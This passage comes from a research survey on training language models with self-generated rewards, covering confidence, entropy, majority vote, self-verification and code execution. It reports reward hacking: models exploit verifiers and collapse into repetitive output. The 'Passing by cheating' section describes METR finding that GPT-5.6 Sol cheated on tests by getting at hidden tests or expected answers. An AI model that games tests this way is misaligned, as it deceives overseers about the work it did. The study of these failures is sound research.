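| Probability of the whole response | p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × pₙ(yₙ) |

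Entropy and self-certainty can rank the same distributions differently. In the four-token example, entropy is 0.17 when one token has a probability of 0.97 and 0.70 when two tokens are nearly tied. A reward for low entropy therefore favours the first case, but self-certainty is higher in the second.

Using the probability of the whole response as the reward strongly favours short answers. If the model gives every token it writes a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, while a hundred-token answer has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 0.00003. The long answer would need a probability of 0.99 for every token to score slightly higher than the short one. The average log-probability, which divides the total by the number of tokens, removes this bias, since both answers score −0.105 when every token has a probability of 0.9. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues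 (2025) added this division by length to a reward that originally lacked it.

Rewards that average over tokens have a different weakness, because the model can raise them by repeating itself. Suppose a response has 20 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5. If the model then repeats one of its sentences for 80 tokens, each with an entropy of 0.02, the average falls to (20 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.02) / 100, or 0.116. The reward rises from −0.5 to −0.116, although the model is no more certain about any step of the solution. Repetition can also raise self-certainty, as the added problems did for the frozen scorer.

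He and colleagues trained one model with five internal rewards, and the failures matched this arithmetic. Accuracy rose and then fell with every reward. The probability reward made the answers shorter, and the entropy rewards made the model repeat itself. Accuracy declined more gradually with self-certainty and the majority vote.

### Why accuracy rises and then falls

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in several models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on MATH problems, using self-certainty, token entropy and average log-probability as rewards. Accuracy usually rose for about 20 steps and then declined, eventually falling below its starting level. Some runs broke down suddenly, with extremely large gradients and much shorter responses. Qwen2.5-Math, however, improved throughout training. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little, and some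 became worse.

Their explanation starts from a proof that, for a simplified policy, all three rewards reduce entropy. At first this helps a base model follow instructions and give its answer in the expected form, while its reasoning improves only a little. Later, lower entropy makes words such as "but", "wait" and "because" rarer. These words often come where the model is uncertain because a solution could continue in several ways, and Zhang and colleagues argue that losing them damages multi-step reasoning. A model tuned to follow instructions has little to gain because it starts with low entropy and already gives answers in the expected form. To test this, they averaged the weights of base and instruction-tuned models in different proportions and trained the mixtures with self-certainty as the reward.

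The explanation of the early gains agrees with what Zhao and colleagues saw in the first ten steps. The explanation of the decline is weaker. These words became rarer as accuracy fell, but that does not show that their loss caused the fall. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one case of a different kind of failure, in which a model kept its habit of checking and still reasoned badly. An early and a late version of a model trained with Intuitor attempted the same problem, about the divisors of 284. The early version solved it in 2,691 tokens. The late version used 3,641 tokens and checked its list of divisors repeatedly, but left out 142, which it had calculated a few lines before. Its average self-certainty was higher than the early version's.

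He and colleagues instead argue that the result depends on whether the starting model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Entropy alone doesn't show this, because a model with low entropy may be confident in right answers or wrong ones. Their account would also fit the exception of Qwen2.5-Math, because a specialised mathematics model's confidence is more likely to match its correctness.

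Lu and colleagues show mathematically how a confidence reward can produce both the rise and the fall. Their small model has three kinds of response: a wrong one with low self-certainty, a correct one with one unit more of it, and a confidently wrong one with two units more than the first. Training multiplies their probabilities by 1, e^θ and e^(2θ), respectively, then rescales them to sum to one. As training continues, θ grows.

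| θ | Wrong, low certainty | Correct | Wrong, high certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

At first, correct responses replace the hesitant wrong ones. Accuracy peaks at about 52 per cent, then falls as the confidently wrong response takes over. Self-certainty keeps rising as accuracy falls. Under a majority vote, a response with a starting probability of 1 per cent would almost never win. A confidence reward can make such a response dominant, because the reward does not depend on how common the response is.

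Lu and colleagues chose these numbers to produce the effect, so the example proves only that it can happen. The effect requires the model to be more confident in a wrong response than in the correct one. Language models can easily produce such wrong responses, since a stock phrase that doesn't address the problem is highly predictable.

### Comparing several levels of certainty

When Lu and colleagues tested Intuitor on Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on MATH fell from 73.4 per cent at step 30 to zero at step 80, while average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5. They suspected that the average obscured important differences within each response, so they ranked each response's tokens by self-certainty and rewarded the average self-certainty of only one part of the ranking. Rewarding the most certain tenth brought fast gains and then a steep decline. Rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more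 of the gain, and final accuracy was about 60 per cent.

Selective internal feedback (SIF) ranks each response's tokens by self-certainty and takes the average in ten windows of 100 tokens, spaced from the most certain tokens to the least certain. A response beats another if its average is higher in at least eight windows. It earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other responses to the same problem, and 0 otherwise. The trainer skips any problem on which all rewards are equal and excludes responses shorter than 550 tokens.

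The table gives average percentage accuracy on 12 mathematics and science tests. Lu and colleagues used the version of the model with the best validation accuracy for Intuitor and true answers, but the SIF figures come from the end of training.

| Model | Before training | Intuitor | SIF | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
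| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

Surprisingly, SIF did better than true answers on both Qwen models, though each method was run only once, so chance may have contributed. SIF lowered Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.1 to 83.6 per cent.

Simpler changes did not make training as stable. When Lu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to the two responses with the highest average self-certainty, accuracy on MATH rose to 75.9 per cent and then fell to 6.1 per cent. When they discarded 40 per cent of responses at random, final accuracy was 15.1 per cent. The 550-token minimum probably helps, because it stops the model from learning to write very short, predictable responses. But in a separate comparison, the minimum alone raised Intuitor's final accuracy only from 62.7 to 65.2 per cent, while SIF reached 72.7 per cent.

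Lu and colleagues also report that, at the end of training, the responses SIF kept for training were 2.2 points more accurate than the full batch. This does not show that the reward itself favoured correct answers, because the kept responses include both those that earned a 1 and those that earned a 0.

The main runs lasted 115 steps, or one pass through the training problems. They show that SIF lasts longer than Intuitor, which collapsed within that time, but they were too short to show that SIF prevents collapse. The learning rate also shrank towards zero by the end of each run, so the model barely changed in the last steps and its accuracy could hardly fall. Separate runs on test questions lasted only 80 steps. Lu and colleagues do not claim to have proved that SIF is stable.

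### Combining confidence with agreement

Joarder and colleagues pair self-certainty with a reward for agreement, equal to the share of attempts that reach the same final answer. A predictable response that never gives an answer gets no agreement reward. Self-certainty covers the text before the answer, which the agreement reward leaves out.

The two scores have very different ranges, so the method converts each to a GRPO-style advantage before averaging. When the researchers added the raw scores first, self-certainty had 10 to 20 times as much influence on the update as agreement, and accuracy on GSM8K at step 280 was 46.5 per cent instead of 67.2.

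The training also uses a penalty called KL-Cov, which targets the tokens most responsible for the loss of entropy. For each token, the trainer multiplies how far its log-probability is above the batch average by how far its advantage is above the average. The product is large for tokens that are already likely and belong to highly rewarded attempts. Reinforcing these tokens makes the model more predictable, so the trainer penalises changes to the probabilities of the 2 per cent of tokens with the largest products.

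The table gives the GSM8K accuracy, in per cent, of the runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which show how much each part contributes. Each run lasted 340 steps, except the agreement run, which ended at step 280.

| Reward | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 74.9 | 73.2 |
| Self-certainty | 72.9 | 0.0 |
| Agreement | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| Both | 73.2 | 1.1 |
| Both, with KL-Cov | 73.0 | 64.9 |

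When self-certainty was the only reward, responses shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100. The collapsed model wrote that it would solve the problem step by step, named the first step, and then repeated itself without doing any calculation. Confidently wrong responses like this also take over in the constructed example. The collapse shows that a reward can be exploited even when the current model computes the scores. Training on agreement alone also failed, but there the responses grew longer and mostly ended in the same answer.

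When self-certainty was the only reward, accuracy fell below 1 per cent after step 200 even with KL-Cov. With both rewards, the benefit of KL-Cov depended on the model. On Qwen2.5-3B, final accuracy on GSM8K was about 80 per cent with or without KL-Cov, but on MATH-500 it was 62.2 per cent with KL-Cov and 47.4 per cent without.

Without KL-Cov, training the smaller model on the paired rewards still looked stable at step 200, when accuracy on GSM8K was between 65 and 73 per cent. Accuracy then fell to 56.6 per cent at step 240 and 1.1 per cent at step 260.

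The full method continued for 80 steps beyond that collapse, so KL-Cov delayed failure by at least that much. A longer run might still have failed. Its 340 steps amount to fewer than six passes through the data, and He and colleagues' most stable majority-vote run lasted about 1,000 steps before it collapsed. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy had already fallen 8 points from its peak. Runs on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base stopped at steps 240 and 200, so they show only that the method outlasted self-certainty alone.

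Joarder and colleagues ran each configuration once, and they claim only that their method resists collapse. The paper's current title calls the method "collapse-resistant", but Lu and colleagues cite it under a title that calls the method "collapse-free".

A collapsed model may not have lost all its knowledge. By step 340 of training on self-certainty, Qwen2.5-3B's score on GSM8K had fallen to zero, but the model still scored 28 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, down from a best of 39.3. Joarder and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to the limited choice of answers. However, their MMLU-Pro prompts also included five worked examples, while the mathematics tests used the same style of prompt as training. Part of the collapse may therefore be behaviour that the training prompt triggers. Testing the collapsed model on GSM8K with worked examples in the prompt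 would help separate the two explanations.

Even before collapse, a model could give a correct final answer after faulty work. One GSM8K problem compares a party venue that costs $200 plus $5 per guest for food with another that charges $25 per guest, food included. The costs are equal when 200 + 5x = 25x, which gives ten guests. A model trained with both rewards added the food to the wrong venue, wrote 200 = 30x, and got x = 20/3. It then gave 10 as its final answer, which the test counted as correct. A reward for agreement would also credit this answer if other attempts ended in 10, and self-certainty would measure only how predictable the tokens were.

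## Puzzles and code: agreement compared with running the program

Substituting the wrong result x = 20/3 back into the party problem gives costs of about $233 and $167, which exposes the mistake. Almost all puzzles and programming tasks allow a similar check. A solution may be hard to find, but once it is written, a computer can run it. This makes rewards easy to compute and lets researchers measure exactly how often an internally generated reward is wrong.

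### The gap between producing and checking

In the puzzle Countdown, the player combines a few given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. If the numbers are 6, 9, 13 and 44 and the target is 83, there are 24 orders for the numbers, 64 ways to choose three operations and 5 ways to place the brackets. That makes 7,680 expressions, although many are equivalent. One solution is 13 × (9 − 6) + 44. Checking it means doing three operations and confirming that each number appears once. With six numbers there are about 31 million expressions, but a check still needs only five operations.

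A computer can try all 7,680 expressions almost instantly, so this small puzzle is hard only for a language model, which has to work out an answer in text. Other tasks have a much wider gap between finding an answer and checking it. He et al. give the example of a mathematical proof that may take years to discover but that the proof checker Lean can verify in seconds.

The check must cover every rule, because a program that looked only at the value would accept the bare number 83, which equals the target. A majority vote has a different problem. One attempt may end in 13 × (9 − 6) + 44 and another in 44 + (9 − 6) × 13. Both are right, but a program that compares the text would count them as different answers. Comparing their values doesn't help either, because every attempt has the same target.

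### A model that marks its own Countdown answers

He et al. tested whether a model could check its own solutions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown problems and kept another 1,000 for validation. The model wrote a solution and then, under a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct. They compared this self-verification method with a confidence reward (the average log-probability of the response) and with true scores from a program.

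Both models reached higher validation accuracy with self-verification than with the confidence reward, but the self-verification reward was often wrong. Reward accuracy, the share of attempts whose training reward matches the true one, fell at around step 200, then recovered and settled above 0.5. Meanwhile, the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. According to He and colleagues, reward accuracy fell because the policy was exploiting the verifier, and its recovery is a sign that the model was really learning to solve the puzzles.

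A reward can teach a model something even when its accuracy is just above 0.5. If a check accepts a fraction *a* of correct attempts and a fraction *b* of wrong ones, correct attempts earn *a* − *b* more on average, so training tends to favour them as long as *a* is larger than *b*. A program that applies all the rules has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. A majority vote that settles on a wrong answer has *a* = 0 and *b* above zero, so it pushes the model towards wrong answers.

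The same two shares show why the recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. If s is the share of attempts that are correct, then

reward accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − b)

Reward accuracy can rise without the model getting better at spotting mistakes. Suppose the model accepts every correct solution and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. Its reward accuracy is 0.46 when 40 per cent of its attempts are correct and 0.64 when 60 per cent are. The rise in truly correct solutions is better evidence, since a model that accepted everything would give all its attempts the same reward and learn nothing. The runs lasted only about 500 to 600 steps, too few to rule out a later collapse.

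### Which signal trained the model

He and colleagues describe this experiment ambiguously. They write that the model judges its own solutions, but then that they used a "ground truth scoring function" to compute reward scores. If that function had supplied the training reward for self-verification, the run would have been the same as the comparison run with true scores.

Other parts of the paper show that the training reward was the model's own verdict, and that the scoring function was used to measure how good that reward was. The appendix defines reward accuracy, for majority votes, as agreement between the substitute reward and the true one. If the true score had been the training reward, this agreement would have stayed perfect instead of falling at step 200. The paper also describes the "Self-Verify Reward" as the "proxy reward used during training". Under both verification prompts,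 printed in the appendix, the model has to do the arithmetic itself, without running any code.

He and colleagues nevertheless discuss self-verification as an example of an external reward, and in an April 2026 talk they still described the verification procedure as external and objective. They reason that self-verification, like a compiler, uses the gap between producing an answer and checking it. But the verdict in self-verification depends on the model's own judgment, unlike a compiler's result. If the model miscalculates 44 + 6 × 9 − 13 as 83, when it equals 85, and repeats the mistake when checking, it will accept the expression as 83.

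The wording of the prompt also mattered, though it would not affect the result of running the expression. One prompt listed four checks and asked for a verdict. The other covered much the same checks but also told the model to act as a strict verifier, not to look for a new solution, and to reject anything that was not an arithmetic expression. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned only with the stricter prompt. The version already trained to follow instructions learned with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60 per cent to over 80.

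Self-verification is thus an internally generated reward, but it differs from confidence because it depends on how well the model can check an answer, which may be better than how well it can find one. On competition mathematics, rewarding the model's own judgement made Tan and colleagues' model less accurate than before training. A Countdown solution shows all its steps and can be checked in three operations, whereas a model can often do little to check a competition answer such as 43 short of solving the problem again. The Countdown experiment is good evidence that being better at checking answers than finding them can help a model teach itself, but it does not test whether external checks stay reliable as models improve.

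### Confidence rewards for code

Running a program requires test cases and an isolated environment, so developers would save a lot of work if a model's confidence could replace them. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, using 6,753 programming competition problems. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on 800,000 worked examples of reasoning. It wrote 16 attempts per problem, each up to 8,192 tokens long.

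They tried self-certainty, negative token entropy, average log-probability, and the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. They left out majority votes because programs that look quite different can do the same thing, and it is hard to tell whether two programs are equivalent without running them. One could run all the attempts on the same inputs and take a majority vote on the outputs, but this would bring back the need to run code and would still measure only agreement.

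The table gives accuracy in per cent on version 5 of LiveCodeBench, with the training step in brackets.

| Reward | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Final response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2 (50) | 9.3 (200) | under 650 |
| Negative token entropy | 16.6 (30) | 13.9 (160) | about 8,100 |
| Average log-probability | 15.1 (50) | 13.9 (170) | about 8,000 |
| Gap between top two tokens | 15.0 (40) | 13.3 (150) | about 8,180 |

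The model rewarded for passing the tests reached 15.4 per cent at step 100 without collapsing. The model trained on the entropy reward peaked slightly higher, after only 30 steps, but did not keep that score. When Jin and colleagues allowed answers of up to 16,000 tokens at step 80, the model trained on tests scored 17.9 per cent and the best confidence-trained model scored 14.7 per cent.

The main text reports that all four confidence rewards cut responses from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100. The appendix, which follows the runs for longer, reports that three of them ended near the maximum length, with almost no uncertainty left in the text. The paper does not reconcile the two accounts, but both failures follow from a reward that averages over tokens.

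Jin and colleagues say that shorter responses score higher. Dividing by length removes the direct advantage of a short answer, so the higher scores must depend on which tokens are cut. Suppose a response has 7,000 tokens of reasoning with an average log-probability of −0.4 and 300 tokens of code with an average of −0.05. The overall average is about −0.39. If the model cuts the reasoning to 400 tokens, the average rises to −0.25, although the code is no more likely to work. Replacing the cut reasoning with predictable repetition also raises the average.

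More optimisation had opposite effects on accuracy under good and bad rewards. Jin and colleagues updated the model three times on each batch instead of once. With test results as the reward and a looser limit on the size of updates, accuracy peaked at 17.8 per cent and stayed close to that. With the entropy reward, it fell to 8.3 per cent. With the reward for the gap between the top two tokens, however, accuracy ended slightly higher than before.

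They also compared the model's confidence in correct and incorrect programs at step 105. Training on self-certainty had raised its confidence in both, and the confidence levels overlapped more than in the model trained on tests. In mathematics, Zhao and colleagues had found that self-certainty training widened the gap in confidence between correct and incorrect answers. The results may differ because the model at step 105 had already begun to collapse.

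### Limited uses for confidence in code

These rewards might be useful as a warm-up before training on test results. Jin and colleagues took models from several stages of self-certainty training and trained each for another 40 steps with test results as the reward. The model from step 50 reached 15.1 per cent, close to the 15.4 per cent of a model trained on tests from the start. Those from steps 80 and 105 reached only 12.5 and 12.0 per cent. A short warm-up might therefore save some test runs, depending on how well ordinary training does in its first 40 steps, but it did not produce a better model.

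According to the main text, ordinary training cannot repair a late start, but the results in the appendix are mixed. After 105 steps with the entropy reward, 40 steps of training on tests brought the model back to 14.8 per cent.

Training on a small set slowed the collapse but did not prevent it. When the self-certainty model was trained on the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench version 5, its responses shortened sharply at around step 70, and its score on those same problems fell from 16 to 10 per cent. This set is larger than those on which majority-vote training stayed stable and smaller than those on which it collapsed, but the reward and the model are different, so the result does not show the set size at which majority-vote training starts to collapse.

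Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger models and also tested random rewards in two of the three set-ups. The table shows accuracy in per cent on version 5 of LiveCodeBench. The small model appears again because this time it could write up to 16,000 tokens during training.

| Model | Tests | Best confidence reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 18.5 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
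| Qwen3-4B | 34.6 | 41.5 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22.1 | 17.1 | 15.5 |

Random rewards did better than any confidence reward on the smallest model, and only slightly worse than the best one on the largest. The random-reward score for the largest model comes from an evaluation with a longer answer limit, but that change made less than a point of difference to the model trained on tests. For these two models, most of the improvement from confidence rewards may have had little to do with confidence.

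Qwen3-4B is an exception. When trained with self-certainty, it beat the model trained on tests by almost 7 points, and the lead lasted until step 105. Jin and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model can learn from its own confidence. Size alone cannot explain the result, because the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed. The lead disappeared on version 6, which contains newer problems, where self-certainty scored 26.3 per cent and tests 26.5. If the model had already seen some of the older problems, rewarding confidence might have brought out solutions it remembered. The experiment does not test this explanation, and without a random-reward run it is unclear how much of the gain came from self-certainty.

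Jin and colleagues advise putting effort into obtaining tests, for instance by building environments that generate them, and otherwise using confidence rewards only early in training.

### Tasks that an interpreter can mark

Tests usually come with a problem that somebody has written. In Absolute Zero, a method for training models on code, the model instead sets its own tasks, and an interpreter, the program that runs code, supplies the correct answers. According to He and colleagues, the method needs no human-written problems or solutions, and its only reward comes from checks made by running code.

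Suppose the model writes a program that adds up the distinct numbers in a list, and chooses the input [4, 4, 7]. The interpreter runs it and returns 11. The task is then to work out the output from the program and the input alone. An answer of 15, which counts both fours, earns no reward, even if every other attempt also gives 15. A task can also hide the input and ask for any list that gives 11. The interpreter runs the program on whatever list the model proposes, so [11] and [5, 6] are both correct, and the answers don't need to agree.

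The check is external even though the model wrote the question. In R-Zero, a model also writes its own problems, but He and colleagues list it among the methods that mark answers by majority vote, so a mistake that the model makes consistently becomes the label. In Absolute Zero, a consistent mistake earns no reward. However, the interpreter does not test whether a task is worth learning from, so a model could set itself thousands of correctly marked exercises that have little to do with the programs people need.

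*ReVeal*, a method for training agents that write code, falls between an external check and the model's own verdict. The agent writes a program, writes tests for it, runs them and uses the results to revise its work. In training it did this for three rounds, but on LiveCodeBench it could continue for more than 20. Running the tests shows whether the program agrees with them, but not whether the tests are right. If the agent misreads "at least ten" as "more than ten", it may make the same mistake in both the program and the test, and the program will pass.

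### When the tests are wrong

Tests written by people can fail in the same way. Suppose a task asks for the median of a list, and the tests use only [1, 2, 3] and [4, 6, 9]. A program that returns the middle item without sorting the list passes both. Given [9, 4, 6], it returns 4, but the median is 6. The interpreter runs the program correctly, but b, the share of wrong programs that pass, is still above zero. Training makes such programs more common if they are easier to write than correct ones. To limit this, Jin and colleagues used a collection of problems with extensive test cases added to each one.

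A test can also reject correct work. If a task asks for any two numbers that add up to 10, and the test accepts only 3 and 7, a program that returns 4 and 6 fails. Training then discourages a correct solution and rewards programs that match the test writer's choice. More attempts would not reveal the fault, because the reward still rises as the model learns that choice.

### Passing by cheating

An agent can also pass the tests without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated so often that the estimate of its time horizon was very uncertain. The time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it improves the score by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task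 forbids. Some attempts, for example, obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same agent software.

The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual practice, gives about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but the interval widens to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

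A shortage of long tasks adds to the uncertainty caused by cheating. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take 16 hours or more, so any estimate above that length rests on very little data. METR used other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend, to judge that the model was not far ahead of others.

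This was an evaluation, so it does not show which training rewards led to the behaviour, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. But it does show that an agent can pass a test without completing the task. If these had been training rollouts with a reward for passing, every undetected cheat would have received the same reward as an honest solution. Telling them apart requires checking how the agent reached its result, which the test score alone does not show.

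### What execution settles

Running a program on a particular input shows whether it starts, what it returns, and how much time and memory it uses. This is enough to check a Countdown expression, as long as the check also covers which numbers the expression uses. But most software has to work on inputs that nobody has tried, and larger projects are even harder to check. Jin and colleagues tested only short, self-contained problems, and note that thorough tests rarely exist for real projects.

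Security is especially hard to cover with tests. A website that stores passwords as readable text can pass every login test, because those tests check only that the right password works and a wrong one fails. A developer who knows about this fault can test for it, but an attacker may look for one the developer has not considered. A formal proof can cover all inputs, but only for a property that somebody has stated.

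Some requirements are missing because nobody has decided them. If a program divides a bill of $100 among three people and rounds each share to $33.33, one cent is left over, and the request may not specify who should pay it. Running the program can't settle that question, though a test can enforce an answer once someone has chosen one.

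## Agents that set their own tasks and judge their own answers about images

Absolute Zero can use an interpreter to check answers to tasks that nobody has labelled, but photographs have no comparable checker. If a model generates a question about how many boats are in a harbour, checking its answer requires a count made independently of the model. In *EvoLMM*, Thawakar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) tried to train a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, without such a count. They trained it on questions it had written and based its rewards on how far its answers agreed with one another.

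### How EvoLMM sets and marks its questions

Thawakar and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They collected about 6,000 images of charts, infographics, scientific diagrams and geometric figures, without any questions or answers. They froze the model's weights and added two small sets of trainable weights. With one set, the model acts as a proposer, which writes a question about an image. With the other, it acts as a solver, which answers the question five times.

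Each attempt by the solver earns

solver reward = p^0.7 × length factor

where p is the share of the five attempts that gave the same answer. The length factor is 1 if the attempt uses at most six words before its answer, and falls by 0.1 for every six words beyond that. The proposer's reward depends on the entropy H of the five answers, which is zero when they all agree and rises as they spread out:

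proposer reward = exp(−(H − 0.90)² / (2 × 0.35²))

The table works out both rewards for several splits, using natural logarithms and ignoring the length factor.

| Split of the five answers | Solver reward for the most common answer | H | Proposer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 4, 1 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.53 | 1.33 | 0.47 |
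| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.32 | 1.61 | 0.13 |

The solver's reward is highest when its answers all agree, while the proposer's is highest when the solver's answers agree only partly. As the solver becomes more consistent, the proposer has to write harder questions to keep its reward high.

Both formulas use only the wording and length of the solver's answers, so the image affects the reward only through the model's own reading of it. The proposer's formula also treats all disagreement alike, whether the question is difficult, vague or about something too small to read. Early in training, the proposer wrote "Count the shapes" for a bar chart, and the solver answered 2, D, Yes, C and 2. Near the end, it asked which corner of a figure could be reached from P without crossing a diagonal, and four of the five answers were R, though this agreement does not show that R is correct. Thawakar and colleagues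 call the early question under-specified and treat the later answers as highly structured reasoning, but their formula gives the proposer 0.47 for the first question and 0.52 for the second.

### A shared perceptual error

Suppose a harbour photograph shows six boats, two of them moored so close together that they look like one. Of eight rollouts that count the boats, seven answer five and one answers six. A majority-vote reward is 1 for each of the seven wrong rollouts and 0 for the correct one. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so GRPO gives each wrong rollout an advantage of +0.38 and the correct one −2.65. The update makes "five" more likely, and repeated voting would concentrate the model's answers further on five. If the reward came from the true count, the correct rollout would get +2.65 and each of the others −0.38.

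EvoLMM's continuous reward narrows the difference but still gives the wrong answer a higher score. Before any adjustment for length, each rollout that answered five gets 0.91 and the one that answered six gets 0.23.

The two training methods treat unanimous errors differently. If all eight rollouts answered five, the model would learn nothing under GRPO. EvoLMM instead subtracts a moving average of earlier rewards. If that average were 0.7, every rollout would have an advantage of +0.3, and training would reinforce the wrong count. The proposer's reward would be only 0.04, which discourages similar questions, but it would be the same if all eight rollouts had correctly answered six.

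Voting works well against mistakes that rollouts make independently. If each of the eight rollouts had a separate 30 per cent chance of missing a boat, at least seven would do so in only about 1 in 775 questions. But the model first converts the photograph into numbers, and all the rollouts start from this same encoding. If the encoding merges two boats, nearly every rollout will miss one. Weak models' wrong answers in mathematics were often scattered, but rollouts that share a misreading give the same wrong answer, which wins the vote.

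Thawakar and colleagues report that their solver is sometimes misled by thin lines, tiny grids and dense legends. It could easily misread such details in the same way across several attempts.

### Checking the reasoning with tools

*Agent0-VL* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model judging visual reasoning through text alone may reward an answer that sounds plausible but does not match the image. The paper's agent is a single model that alternates between the roles of solver and verifier. As solver, it reasons and calls tools such as Python and image cropping. As verifier, it can call tools again before giving each step a score from −1 to 1, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a short critique.

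The reward for a step is the score multiplied by the confidence, plus a correctness term based on the tools, minus a penalty that keeps the two roles consistent. If confidence falls below 0.7, the model rewrites the step and receives a slightly smaller reward. The total for a rollout also includes a reward for the final outcome, but Liu and colleagues do not explain where that reward comes from in the self-judged stage.

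The tool results are external, but the score and confidence come from the model. Suppose the harbour question asks how many people the boats can carry if each holds four. The solver counts five boats, and Python correctly multiplies five by four to get 20. If the verifier also counts five boats and gives the step a score of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9, the step's reward is 0.81 before the other terms. Cropping the photograph might reveal the sixth boat, but only if the model crops the right area and reads it correctly.

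Liu and colleagues describe the method as working with zero external reward, but this is true of its last stage at most. They first trained the model on about 200,000 worked examples, made with GPT-5 and a larger Qwen model as teachers. They then ran two passes of reinforcement learning with external signals of correctness, followed by one pass in which the model judged its own answers.

The experiments suggest that the tools mattered. The starting model averaged 50.3 per cent on mathematics tests, and training on the worked examples alone raised this to 51.8. The full method reached 59.4, but only 53.1 without tools. The solver also lost its tools in that version, so the difference combines better problem-solving with better rewards. The model trained only on worked examples had neither stage of reinforcement learning, so comparing it with the full method does not show how much of the gain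 came from the model's own verdicts.

### A game with a known answer

*Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that allows an external check without labels. Five copies of a model play: four civilians, who see the same image, and a spy, who sees a blank one. Each player gives two clues about the image, and the spy tries to blend in by using the others' clues. The civilians then vote on who the spy is. The program assigned the roles, so it can mark each vote without any information about the image. A correct vote earns 1, a wrong vote −1, and an answer of "n/a" (unsure) −0.5.

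This check establishes who had the blank image, but not what the other image showed. Suppose three civilians see five boats and the fourth mentions a sixth. The three may vote against the fourth. If they do, each loses a point, which discourages the false accusation, but the penalty is no evidence that the sixth boat exists.

Clue rewards depend entirely on the players' votes. With the published settings, if the fourth civilian votes correctly for the spy, its accurate clue earns about −0.22 and each of the other civilians earns about +0.08, so training on clues would favour the shared error.

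Wang and colleagues intended the smaller penalty for "n/a" to encourage players to admit uncertainty. But a civilian has only four suspects, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time and earns an average of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5. This equals the reward for answering "n/a", and any useful clue raises the average reward for guessing. A player maximizing its average reward therefore never has a reason to prefer "n/a" to its best guess.

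Wang and colleagues compared training on both the clue and vote stages with training on each alone. When they trained only on clues, progress was slower and levelled off early. On LogicVista, a visual reasoning test, training on both finished 2 percentage points above training on clues alone and 1 point above training on votes alone. They explain that clue rewards are only as useful as the players' ability to identify the spy. The result supports adding an external check, although the differences are small and come from one test.

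### Self-set tasks without images

Two text-based methods show how much an agent can learn from its own judgement without reading images. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained one language model to propose questions, solve them and judge the solutions. Half the solver's reward comes from the judge, and half from a program that checks whether the answer appears in the required tags. The proposer's reward has three equal parts: the judge's rating of the question, the question's difficulty, and correct format. Difficulty is 1 minus the solver's average score, so a question can look hard because the judge rejects correct answers.

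The judge itself earns a reward only for stating its score in the right format. Nothing in its reward favours accurate marking.

Even so, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's average over 22 tests rose from 55.3 to 58.5 per cent when training began with 16 questions the model had generated. Starting with 967 unlabelled questions from existing collections raised it to 59.9 per cent. For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran Absolute Zero for 100 steps and got 57.7 per cent. The judge's ratings of questions seem to have been useful, because the average fell from 59.9 to 56.2 per cent when the researchers stopped using them to filter out poor questions. They also report that models trained with the method kept improving for more than 250 steps.

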